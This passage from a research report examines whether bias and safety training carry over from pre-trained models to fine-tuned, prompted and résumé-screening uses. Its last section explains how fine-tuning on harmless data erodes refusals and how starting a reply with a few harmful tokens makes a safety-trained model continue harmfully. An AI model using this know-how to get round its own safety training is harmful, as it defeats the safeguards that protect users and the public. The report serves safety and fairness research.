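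Downstream bias barely changed. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography had used "he". Even the model with random weights had much the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pre-trained one (a correlation of 0.93), though it was less accurate (80.4% against 86.3%). That model had learned no stereotypes from the web, so it must have learned this pattern from the biographies. The interventions had a little more effect on bias in classifying toxic comments, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

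And yet for the ordinary, unaltered model, intrinsic and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. The explanation Steed and colleagues offer is a common cause: the same culture produced both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data. They checked this with a regression,

log(ratio of true positive rates) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies in the occupation + adjustments for template and model version.

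A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing intrinsic bias by 0.3, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Intrinsic bias had a more noticeable effect for toxic comments, but the fine-tuning data still had a larger effect.

Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but this left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Deleting every comment that mentions an identity term removed the bias only if the model had no pre-training. Pre-trained RoBERTa still classified a text consisting of the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people use the word on the web. Some bias therefore does transfer, and it can survive careful cleaning of the fine-tuning data. The tests of intrinsic bias did not show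 how much would transfer.

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied a broader sample of 28 models: seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and three debiased copies of each. They compared three intrinsic measures with three downstream ones using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The highest τ was 0.53, or agreement on about 76% of pairs, between the StereoSet score, an intrinsic measure, and bias in judging whether two sentences mean the same. Between the StereoSet score and bias in predicting occupations, τ was −0.02, or agreement on 49% of pairs, so the score was no better than chance at identifying which of two models was less biased on that task. Only two of the nine pairings of measures had a statistically significant correlation when Kaneko and colleagues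 used the models as they were before fine-tuning, and only one did when they used the fine-tuned models.

Kaneko and colleagues also saved a copy of each model every 500 training steps and found that downstream bias rose in both the original and the debiased versions. Models can learn bias from prejudiced sentences in the new data or from prejudiced labels on harmless sentences, as when an annotator marks "a woman is walking" as following from "a nurse is walking". Debiasing held up best on the sentence-similarity task, which had only 5,700 training examples, while the other two tasks had 251,000 and 393,000. Kaneko and colleagues think the shorter training left the models less opportunity to relearn bias. If so, a deployer who fine-tunes briefly keeps more of the developer's bias or debiasing than one who fine-tunes for longer.

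### Evidence that bias and its removal can carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success by removing bias at a different stage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on the names of groups, such as "Muslim". They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the model on new data, without taking any further steps to reduce bias.

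In the simplest version, the data for both stages came from the same collection. Jin and colleagues measured bias by adding up how far each group's false positive rate lay from the overall rate on 77,000 test sentences built from templates. The total was 17.7 without a penalty in the first stage and 10.0 with one. Applying the penalty in the final stage, which the deployer would have to do, lowered the total to 4.8. On test data from the collection itself, the first-stage penalty had a much smaller effect, lowering the total from 37.4 to 34.3. Jin and colleagues report that the benefit also carried over to other tasks and domains, although it was less stable when one model was trained to remove several biases at once.

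Kaneko and colleagues fairly objected that Jin and colleagues tested only one model. They also said the evidence came from two datasets, both about gender stereotypes, but Jin and colleagues used six, and only two of those were about gender. The two sets of results may well be compatible. Jin and colleagues corrected the model while it was learning a task, so it may have learned to do that task without relying on group names. Kaneko and colleagues edited general associations before the model had learned any task, and learning one could easily bring them back.

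Bias can carry over as persistently as its removal does. Salman and colleagues found in 2022 that biases in pre-trained image models can persist after fine-tuning even when the new training data are balanced. This agrees with what Steed and colleagues saw for the word "gay".

### When the two measures agree

Some early studies compared different biases under the same name. One of the WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used measures whether men are associated with mathematics and women with the arts, whereas WinoBias measures gender bias about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the downstream tests. For pronoun resolution, the correlation with WEAT rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between 0.83 and 0.91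 with the new ones.

That is a large change, but the case is favourable because Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to alter the embeddings, so they had moved the words the test depends on. For hate speech, matching the lists helped little (correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33). They suspect that the tasks differ in kind. WinoBias depends entirely on which job the system links to which pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero, meaning no measured bias, still gave a system that scored about 10 points higher on the stereotypical sentences.

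The test sentences matter as much as the word lists. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the vectors of models fine-tuned to predict occupations. Ease of extraction explained 57% of the variation in a downstream measure of bias (r² = 0.567) when the vectors came from biographies, but only 2.5% when they came from WinoBias sentences. An intrinsic measure can therefore predict downstream bias quite well if the tester uses data like the product's. But a tester who has such data with labels can usually test the product directly.

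Downstream measures also have a weakness, which is that they can depend on how many women and men in the test set hold each occupation. Orgad and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.71 between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in precision between women and men. For the same classifier, the correlation was −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. A made-up example shows how the gap can reverse. Of 1,000 women, 90 are nurses, and of 1,000 men, 10 are. A classifier finds 90% of the nurses of each sex, and wrongly labels 2% of the other women and 1% of the other men as nurses. Its precision is 82% for women and 48% for men. With 50 nurses of each sex and the same error rates, its precision would be 70% for women and 83% for men.

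The language studies show that a developer cannot publish one intrinsic bias score and expect it to rank the products that other people will build, whether on frozen vectors or by fine-tuning. Prompted models, which receive no new training data, are a separate case.

### The same medical models in several modes

Medical imaging allows a closer comparison because researchers have measured the same kind of downstream bias under different heads and forms of training. The FairMedFM benchmark, by Ruinan Jin and colleagues (not the Xisen Jin of the hate speech experiments), covers 20 models and 17 collections of images. Its comparison of a linear head on frozen vectors with LoRA was an earlier example of a gap that changes direction. The fuller results, averaged over collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, are harder to summarize.

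| Measure | Linear head, frozen model | LoRA | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 76.07 | 82.52 | LoRA |
| AUC, women | 75.51 | 83.25 | LoRA |
| AUC, men | 76.04 | 81.30 | LoRA |
| AUC gap between the sexes | 0.53 | 1.95 | Linear head |
| Calibration gap between the sexes | 0.75 | 0.35 | LoRA |
| AUC adjusted for the gap | 75.87 | 81.72 | LoRA |

The AUC gap almost quadrupled while the calibration gap halved. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order in which the system ranks patients, while calibration depends on the probabilities themselves. In a well-calibrated system, about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of disease have it. If a system halved the probability it should report for every woman, the women would keep their order and their AUC would stay the same, but their probabilities would be poorly calibrated. A hospital should care more about ranking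 if it uses the system to decide whom to examine first, and more about calibration if doctors act on the percentage.

The adjusted AUC divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the standard deviation between the groups. With gaps this small, the divisor is close to 1 (about 1.01 for LoRA), so the measure mostly reflects overall AUC. That is defensible here because LoRA improved results for both sexes, though it helped women more. When Jin and colleagues combined LoRA with LAFTR, a method for making a model's vectors fairer, the gap shrank from 1.95 to 0.62, but AUC fell below plain LoRA's for both sexes, to 80.08 for women and 80.70 for men. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have recommended adding LAFTR.

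The figure of 0.53 can also hide larger gaps within individual collections. It is the difference between two averages, so a gap in favour of men in one collection offsets a gap in favour of women in another. Jin and colleagues tested 11 models with linear heads on frozen vectors. All 11 did better on men in FairVLMed10k, a collection of eye scans, by between 1.5 and 5.8 points. In BRSET, a Brazilian collection of eye photographs, 10 of the 11 did better on women. Knowing which patients a system will see is therefore more useful for predicting which sex it will serve better than knowing which of these models it contains. This counts against the model view, which implies that a biased model would keep its bias from one collection to the next.

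The choice of head can also change which group a model does better on. With a linear head, CLIP was 6.8 points better on women in BRSET (88.85 against 82.03). Jin and colleagues also tried a method that starts from CLIP's vectors for written descriptions of each diagnosis and tunes only those vectors. With this method, CLIP was 1.7 points better on men (88.64 against 86.89). Repeated runs differed by far less than this, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the reversal. Reversals of this size are not typical, though. The other five models tested with the second method still did better on women in BRSET, and in FairVLMed10k CLIP did better on men with both methods, by 4.3 points with the linear head and 1.9 with the second method.

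### Encoding race and using it

Many people worry about medical models because their vectors reveal a patient's race, which a head could then use. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that encode race more strongly also perform less equally across patient groups. The researchers froze Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model, and trained three different adapters to recognise eight findings, such as pneumonia. The simplest was a set of linear heads on the final vector. The second added a small network between the vector and the heads, with about 600,000 parameters. The third, attention pooling, had 38 million parameters and used four layers of the model instead of only the last. They trained the adapters on about 332,000 images from one American collection and tested them on a set with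 equal numbers from each group and the same rates of disease.

Attention pooling was the most accurate on all eight findings. On pneumonia, for instance, AUC rose from 79.1 with linear heads to 81.2 with the small network and 85.5 with attention pooling. But higher accuracy did not reliably narrow or widen the gaps between groups. Attention pooling narrowed the gaps between races for lung lesions and widened the gaps between types of X-ray view for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). The most extreme gaps appeared with the linear heads.

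To measure how strongly each adapter encoded race, Gupta and colleagues trained a separate classifier, known as a probe, to predict race from what the adapter had learned. They compared four choices of layers in attention pooling. For Black patients, the probe reached an AUC of 88.0 with the early layers (2 to 5) and 95.1 with the late ones (9 to 12). The early layers encoded race most weakly of the four and gave the largest gaps in performance. Evenly spaced layers also gave some of the largest gaps, but the probe reached 94.6 there, so the strength of encoding did not appear to predict the gaps, at least for this model and this collection.

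The toy encoder from earlier in this report shows why it need not. A probe that reads only its second number identifies the group every time, so the encoding could not be stronger, yet the hiring head (1, 0) ignores that number and treats both groups alike. In general, for a linear head with weights w,

difference between the groups' average scores = w · (average vector of A − average vector of B).

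A probe succeeds if the groups' vectors differ in any direction, but the head uses that difference only if its weight vector w has a component along it. Whether w has such a component depends on the data and the training.

Gaps can also arise when no head uses race. If a disease leaves fainter traces in the X-rays of one group, or the training data contain few cases from that group, the system will distinguish its sick patients from its healthy ones less accurately. Something like this might explain the results from the early layers, although Gupta and colleagues did not test it. Removing all information about race from the vectors would not close such a gap.

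They acknowledge that they relied on AUC within each group, which depends only on how the group's members rank among themselves. It therefore cannot detect a head that uses race to subtract the same amount from every Black patient's score, because their ranking would not change. But a hospital that sends everyone above a fixed score for further tests would then miss more of its sick Black patients. To notice, it would have to compare true positive rates across groups at the threshold it uses.

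## Does bias carry over when the model is used through prompts?

In the fine-tuning studies, the deployer's new data usually influenced downstream bias more than the pre-trained model's intrinsic bias did. Prompting adds no such data, so more of the model's own bias might reach the product. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Bias after Prompting* (2025), using Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They suspected that earlier studies had found weak correlations partly because bias was measured differently before and after adaptation, so they used the same measure for both.

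### One measure before and after prompting

The test consists of 3,160 WinoBias pronoun sentences, half with male pronouns and half with female ones. In half of them the pronoun can refer to only one of the two people, and in the rest it could refer to either. For each occupation, the selection bias is

b = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it does so when the pronoun is female.

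A positive b means the model links the occupation with men. Each model's overall score is the average absolute value of b over 40 occupations, and 0% is ideal. Without the absolute values, a male lean for carpenters would cancel a female lean for nurses.

Sivakumar and colleagues had each model continue a plain sentence and recorded which of two occupations its word probabilities favoured. They then put the same sentence into a multiple-choice question, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options, and gave the model either no worked examples or three. In all four models, the values of b before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering made little difference, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

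Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tried to change the bias with instructions in an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*. Llama 3 8B had a selection bias of 25.8% when the prompt asked it to promote gender equality and 32.8% when asked to embrace misogyny. In both cases, the correlation with the model's word probabilities was at least 0.96.

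This result supports the model view much more strongly than anything from the fine-tuning studies, but Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, not a cause. All four models had also learned much the same stereotypes, which match American employment statistics, so Falcon's word probabilities might predict Llama's prompted answers almost as well as Llama's own do. Correlating each model's word probabilities with the other models' prompted answers would show how much of the 0.94 correlation is specific to each model.

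The correlations for other kinds of bias came from a question-answering test and varied more, from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status. The correlation for age was at least 0.98, but it covers only two classes, old and not old, over five repeated runs, so it shows little more than that the two classes stayed in the same order.

### The pattern can stay while the level changes

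Llama 3 70B had an average selection bias of 21.96% in its word probabilities. Prompting without examples reduced this to 9.88%, although the correlation was still 0.94. With three examples in the prompt, the four models compare as follows.

| Model | Selection bias in word probabilities | Selection bias when prompted with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 11.18% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 27.07% |
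| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 25.72% |

Correlation does not reveal such changes because it is unaffected by scale. Suppose b is +40 for carpenters, 0 for clerks and −40 for nurses, and prompting multiplies each value by 0.45. The new values are +18, 0 and −18. The correlation between the old and new values is 1, but the average absolute bias has fallen from 26.7 to 12.

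If a certificate allowed at most 15% bias, Llama 3 70B would fail when tested on its word probabilities and pass when tested with prompts. A certifier could not measure the word probabilities and apply a standard discount, because the effect of prompting varies between models. Prompting without examples multiplied the average bias by 0.45 for Llama 3 70B and by 0.96 for Falcon. Falcon's average changed little because its bias rose from 39.7% to 45.4% on ambiguous sentences but fell from 19.2% to 11.0% on the others.

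The correlation is also calculated across occupations within one model, so a buyer cannot use it to tell which of two models is less biased. Of the four models, Llama 3 8B was the most biased when measured by word probabilities and the second least biased when prompted with three examples, though only 3.4 points separate it from Mistral in the prompted test.

Some of the drop in Llama 3 70B's bias may come from the "Unknown" option, which is the right answer for ambiguous sentences. That option cannot explain the whole drop, because bias also fell from 5.55% to 2.67% on the unambiguous sentences, where the prompted model was right 98% of the time.

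Deployers can change the level of bias a good deal without meaning to. Llama 3 8B had a selection bias of 30.6% when given 100 worked examples that fit the stereotypes, and 15.1% when given 100 that defied them, chosen mostly from the occupations where the model was most biased. In the second case, the correlation with its word probabilities was still 0.91.

A prompt can even reverse the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues put sentences with the opposite stereotypes before each question, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became −0.62 for Llama 3 8B and −0.80 for Llama 3 70B, but stayed at 0.87 for Falcon. Few employers would write such a prompt, but whether the pattern holds evidently depends on the combination of prompt and model.

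### One task in several uses

Résumé screening, unlike pronoun puzzles, is a real application of these models. Researchers have studied it in several forms, usually by changing the signs of a candidate's race or sex while keeping the qualifications the same. Only some comparisons between these forms can show how a model's use affects its bias, because in others the models differ too.

| What changes | Are the models the same? | Does the favoured group change? |
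|---|---|---|
| The list of names, in ranking by embeddings | Yes | Yes, for race |
| Summarizing or ranking | No | Not comparable |
| The model, with one yes-or-no prompt | No | Yes, for race and gender |
| Comparing pairs or scoring and shortlisting | Yes | For gender, in two of four ethnic groups |
| Forced choice or ties allowed | Yes | An apparent gap disappears |
| One model call or two agents | Yes | Nobody has tested this |

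An employer who ranks résumés by embeddings turns the job description and every résumé into vectors, then picks the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the job description. The job description's vector replaces the head's weights from the toy hiring example, so each vacancy is in effect a new head. Wilson and Caliskan tested this method in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using three embedding models derived from Mistral 7B. They added first names to 554 résumés and checked which ones ranked in the top 10% for jobs in nine occupations. Résumés with White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black names did significantly better in 8.6%. Résumés with White men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test.

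The White names on the first list were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black ones, which roughly matches the American population. When the researchers switched to White and Black names that were equally common, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Both lists are defensible, since the first resembles the applicants an employer would see and the second separates race from how familiar a name is. But an auditor could get either result from the same models doing the same job, depending on which list they used.

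*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested yes-or-no decisions by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. Each of 14 models decided whether to call back each applicant in about 24,000 pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. Because the prompt was fixed, the reversal must come from the weights, and presumably from the developers' later training. Wilson and Caliskan used different models as well as a different task, so comparing these results with their first list doesn't show that ranking favours White applicants while yes-or-no decisions favour Black ones.

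The same problem affects the comparison of summaries with rankings in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Six models summarized résumés, and four embedding models ranked them. Changing the race that a name suggested altered the tone or readability of some summaries (for Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of statistical tests found a difference), but changing the gender had almost no effect. In the rankings, changing either one pushed about 32% of the selected candidates off the shortlist.

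Much of that turnover may not be bias. Swapping names within a group, such as one White woman's name for another's, had a very similar effect. With one embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the candidates out of the top five. The favoured group also depended on the embedding model. White women were most often favoured with a model from Cohere, and White men with one from Mistral.

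In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) compared two hiring formats on the same 18 models. They made 40 versions of each of 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, activities and hobbies that suggest a candidate's ethnicity and sex. In the first format, direct comparison, a model was given one of these versions and the original résumé, and chose one or declared a tie. In the second, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and every résumé with the top score for its job made the shortlist. A model that ignored the additions would have win rates of 50% in the first format and would shortlist all 41 résumés, the original and its 40 versions, in the second.

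On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average distance from this ideal was 0.201 in direct comparison, where win rates were typically about 10 percentage points away from 50%. It was 0.702 in scoring, where a typical group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs. The two scales are hardly comparable, so the higher figure doesn't establish that bias increased. In scoring, a résumé that gets 84 points when another gets 85 counts as missing the top score, and a model whose scores varied at random would also be far from the ideal without favouring any group. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was almost the same in both formats (0.065 and 0.063).

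The order of the groups is more informative. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did better than those with Indian or Malay markers in both formats, as the model view would predict. The ranking by gender was less stable. In scoring, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparison, men still ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women ranked above men among Indian and Malay candidates. The models were the same, so the format must have produced the reversal.

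Such reversals do not always reappear. Lukk found that models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) tested five current models for the same effect in three domains, including hiring, and found a weaker advantage in the ratings and no penalty in the rankings.

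The answer format can also produce a gap that has little to do with the candidates. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose one candidate, they mostly picked whichever came first, and the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, where 1 means equal treatment. When the models could also declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

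Evidence on agents is thinner. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Jian Gao and Hang Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening job applications with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the first, a single model call read both the résumé and the job posting. In the second, an agent that saw only the résumé answered questions from an agent that saw only the posting. Gao and Jiang adjusted the single call's pass mark so that both procedures let through about the same number of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three runs of the single call and 36 passed all three runs of the two-agent procedure, but only 24 passed all six. Repeated runs of the same procedure agreed with each other much more than this, so the choice of procedure changes which individuals get through. The effect on groups remains unknown, because the study did not vary race or sex, and Gao and Jiang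 warn against using their data to judge fairness.

### Adding details about the employer

Most of these tests give the model little information about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple test like this, in which models saw résumés with different names and decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps between Black and White candidates were close to zero, which agrees with earlier studies that found such instructions effective.

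Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The prompts still included the instructions against bias, unchanged. Across all the models and settings, differences in interview rates reached 12 points.

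The prompt details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. For the three commercial models, asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap that Meta's description had produced, but the gap came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For that condition, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its explanations never mentioned either.

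A company that tested its screening prompt before adding the text from its careers page could have found almost no bias and still deployed a biased system.

### Does the context reveal a bias or create one?

On the system view, these results are easy to explain because the bias belongs to the combination of model and prompt, and a different prompt makes a different system. But a defender of the model view can answer that the model was biased all along and the simple test was too weak to show it. Several findings support this answer. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, in every model and with every company. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so the model was not simply following a hint in the text. Gao, Jiang and Yan also found that recent models are biased in the same direction even without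 a description of company culture or an instruction against bias.

A constant bias might also show up in one test and not in another because the pass marks differ. Suppose a model scores each candidate for fit, the scores follow a normal distribution, and one group gets a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. The bonus changes a decision only for candidates close to the pass mark, so the gap in interview rates depends on where the pass mark lies.

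| Interview rate without the bonus | Interview rate with the bonus | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |

The model's preference is the same in all three rows. An auditor using a test that nearly everybody passes would measure less than one point of bias, while an employer who interviews half the applicants would see nearly eight. If company details or a "top 10%" rule change the pass mark, they could reveal an existing bias without increasing it.

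The strongest evidence Karvonen and Marks offer for a common source of the bias comes from changing the models' internal vectors. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they found a direction u in which the vectors for Black and White people differ on average, and likewise for gender. While the model ran, they replaced each vector v with

v′ = v − (u · v − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages were 3 and 1, every vector would end up with the value 2 in that direction. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and typically below 1. It even worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, although names had supplied the original direction.

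So the models seem to represent race in much the same way across these settings, and the biased decisions depend on that representation. This doesn't show that the bias is equally strong in every setting. With a linear head, removing the difference between the groups' average vectors closes the gap in average scores whatever the head's weights are. Similarly, the edit would remove a bias whether the company description had created it or it was already there.

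Comparing the size of the preference before it turns into a decision would separate the two readings better. For a model that answers yes or no, a tester can use

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and model it as

m = fit of the candidate + shift due to the context + δ × group

where group is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If δ stays the same when the tester adds Meta's description, the description has only moved the pass mark and revealed a stable bias. If δ grows, the context has created at least part of the bias. The tester needs access to the probabilities, which the open-weight models in the study provide. For a closed model, a rougher method is to choose résumés so that the simple and the realistic prompt have the same interview rate, and then compare the gaps.

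The tester should also run the simple prompt without any instruction against bias. Perhaps the instruction suppresses a bias in short prompts but not in longer ones. If so, removing it from the simple prompt should produce a large δ. The existing figures give this idea little support, since Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by only 0.37 points without such an instruction in the yes-or-no study. But the two studies used different résumés and prompts, and their interview rates may also have differed.

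Even if δ proves stable for hiring, it may not carry over to other work. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) scored eight models for fairness on 12 datasets from nine areas of use. The 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 ranked second to last on recruitment and first on education. This counts against a general tendency to be fair or unfair, but the datasets measure different kinds of bias, so a model could still have a stable preference within hiring.

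How much testing an employer needs depends on whether δ is stable. If it is, an auditor could measure it once and calculate the gap for any interview rate, much as in the table above. If δ changes with the description of the company, the auditor has to test the prompt the employer will actually use, and test again whenever that description changes.

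## Does safety training survive further fine-tuning?

The prompting studies did not change the model's weights, but many customers do. A company might take a chat model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, train it further on its own customer-service transcripts, and deploy the result. The transcripts contain nothing harmful, and the company does not want to weaken the safeguards. If refusal is a fixed property of the model, it should survive this further training.

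### Harmless data and fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that safety training often does not survive further fine-tuning. They trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after this training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade.

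| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Both earlier models are now old. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two more recent open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the same two collections, without any safety-related questions. The share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled rose substantially with both collections.

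Another experiment tested whether training itself does the damage, regardless of the data. Llama answered the Dolly and Alpaca questions and was then trained on its own answers. Harmfulness ended up far lower than after training on the human-written answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell at first. So the cause seems to be something new in the data's content or format.

The effect also appears in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised their rate of harmful compliance from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The recordings were specially selected, so this result is probably closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary customer would see.

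### One training procedure, several scores

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. After four passes over the Dolly dataset, the safest of the five Llama models fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and the least safe fulfilled 82%. This was the widest spread they found, and some of it comes from the models choosing their words partly at random. Scores also varied when they repeated the test on the same model without retraining it, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

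Anyone using a pass-or-fail test to certify a training procedure, say for a vendor who retrains every month, has to allow for variation between seeds, because any limit between 73% and 82% would pass one of those Llama models and fail another. Certifying one finished model requires allowing only for variation between test runs, but that can be enough to reverse the result. Suppose a model's true rate of fulfilling unsafe requests is 11%, the limit is 10%, and scores from repeated runs are normally distributed around that rate with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model would pass a single test 16% of the time, and would pass on the average of five runs about 1% of the time. But if its owner may repeat the test up to five times and submit the best score, it would pass 58% of the time.

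### Safety and fairness under different methods

Most customers cannot afford to retrain every weight. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared four cheaper methods on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion weights. LoRA and IA³ add small trainable parts inside the model, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning train extra vectors that go in front of the user's text. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and had 235 left after discarding those that had broken down.

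Safety, measured as the share of safe replies to the same kind of harmful requests, fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. This result is much milder than the earlier ones, but the average combines gains and losses. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or slightly raise safety, while the two prompt-based methods tended to lower it. Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline. In a smaller experiment that trained on programming exercises, overall safety fell significantly.

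Fairness got worse more consistently. Taraghi and colleagues gave models stories followed by questions. In one story, a boy and a girl stay behind to talk to their maths teacher, and the model is asked who is bad at maths. The story doesn't contain that information, so the right answer is "unknown". On such ambiguous questions, a quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy. Among the Llama models, whose safety scores were the most stable, a quarter lost at least 30 points.

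Safety and fairness therefore only partly change together. Across all the models, those that became safer also tended to become more accurate on the fairness questions. But changes in safety did not correlate significantly with changes in the bias score for ambiguous questions, which measures how far a model's wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. Gemma tended to become more biased as it became safer. A deployer who rechecks only refusals after fine-tuning could easily miss a loss of fairness, as Taraghi and colleagues warn.

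### The first few words of a reply

Why would summaries or recipes weaken a model's refusals? The best-known explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The chance of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

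and training can make the product small by shrinking the first factor alone. Say the factors start at 0.7 and 0.9, so that 63% of replies are harmful. If safety training cuts the first to 0.01 and leaves the second alone, the rate drops to 0.9%, and the model looks safe. If later training then pushes the first factor up to 0.2, the rate is back at 18%.

Several measurements suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The two versions' probabilities for the tokens of a harmful answer differed mostly in the first few tokens. When researchers started the safety-trained model's reply with five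 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful text 42.1% of the time.

Ordinary training examples rarely open with a refusal, so training on them presumably makes other openings more likely. To test whether this matters, Qi and colleagues changed the training rule so that the first five tokens could not drift far. The rule multiplies the usual adjustment for token t by

2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

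where p_old is the token's probability in the original model, p_new is its probability now, and β sets the strictness. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the multiplier is 0.02 with β = 2, the value for tokens two to five, and 0.89 with β = 0.1, the value for everything after them. (The first token gets an intermediate 0.5.) The table gives the share of harmful replies after training on three harmless tasks. Before training, it was about 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Gemma 1.1.

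| Training task | Llama-2, ordinary training | Llama-2, first tokens protected | Gemma 1.1, ordinary training | Gemma 1.1, first tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

For Llama-2, the protection removed most of the damage. It barely reduced performance on the first two tasks, but it lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

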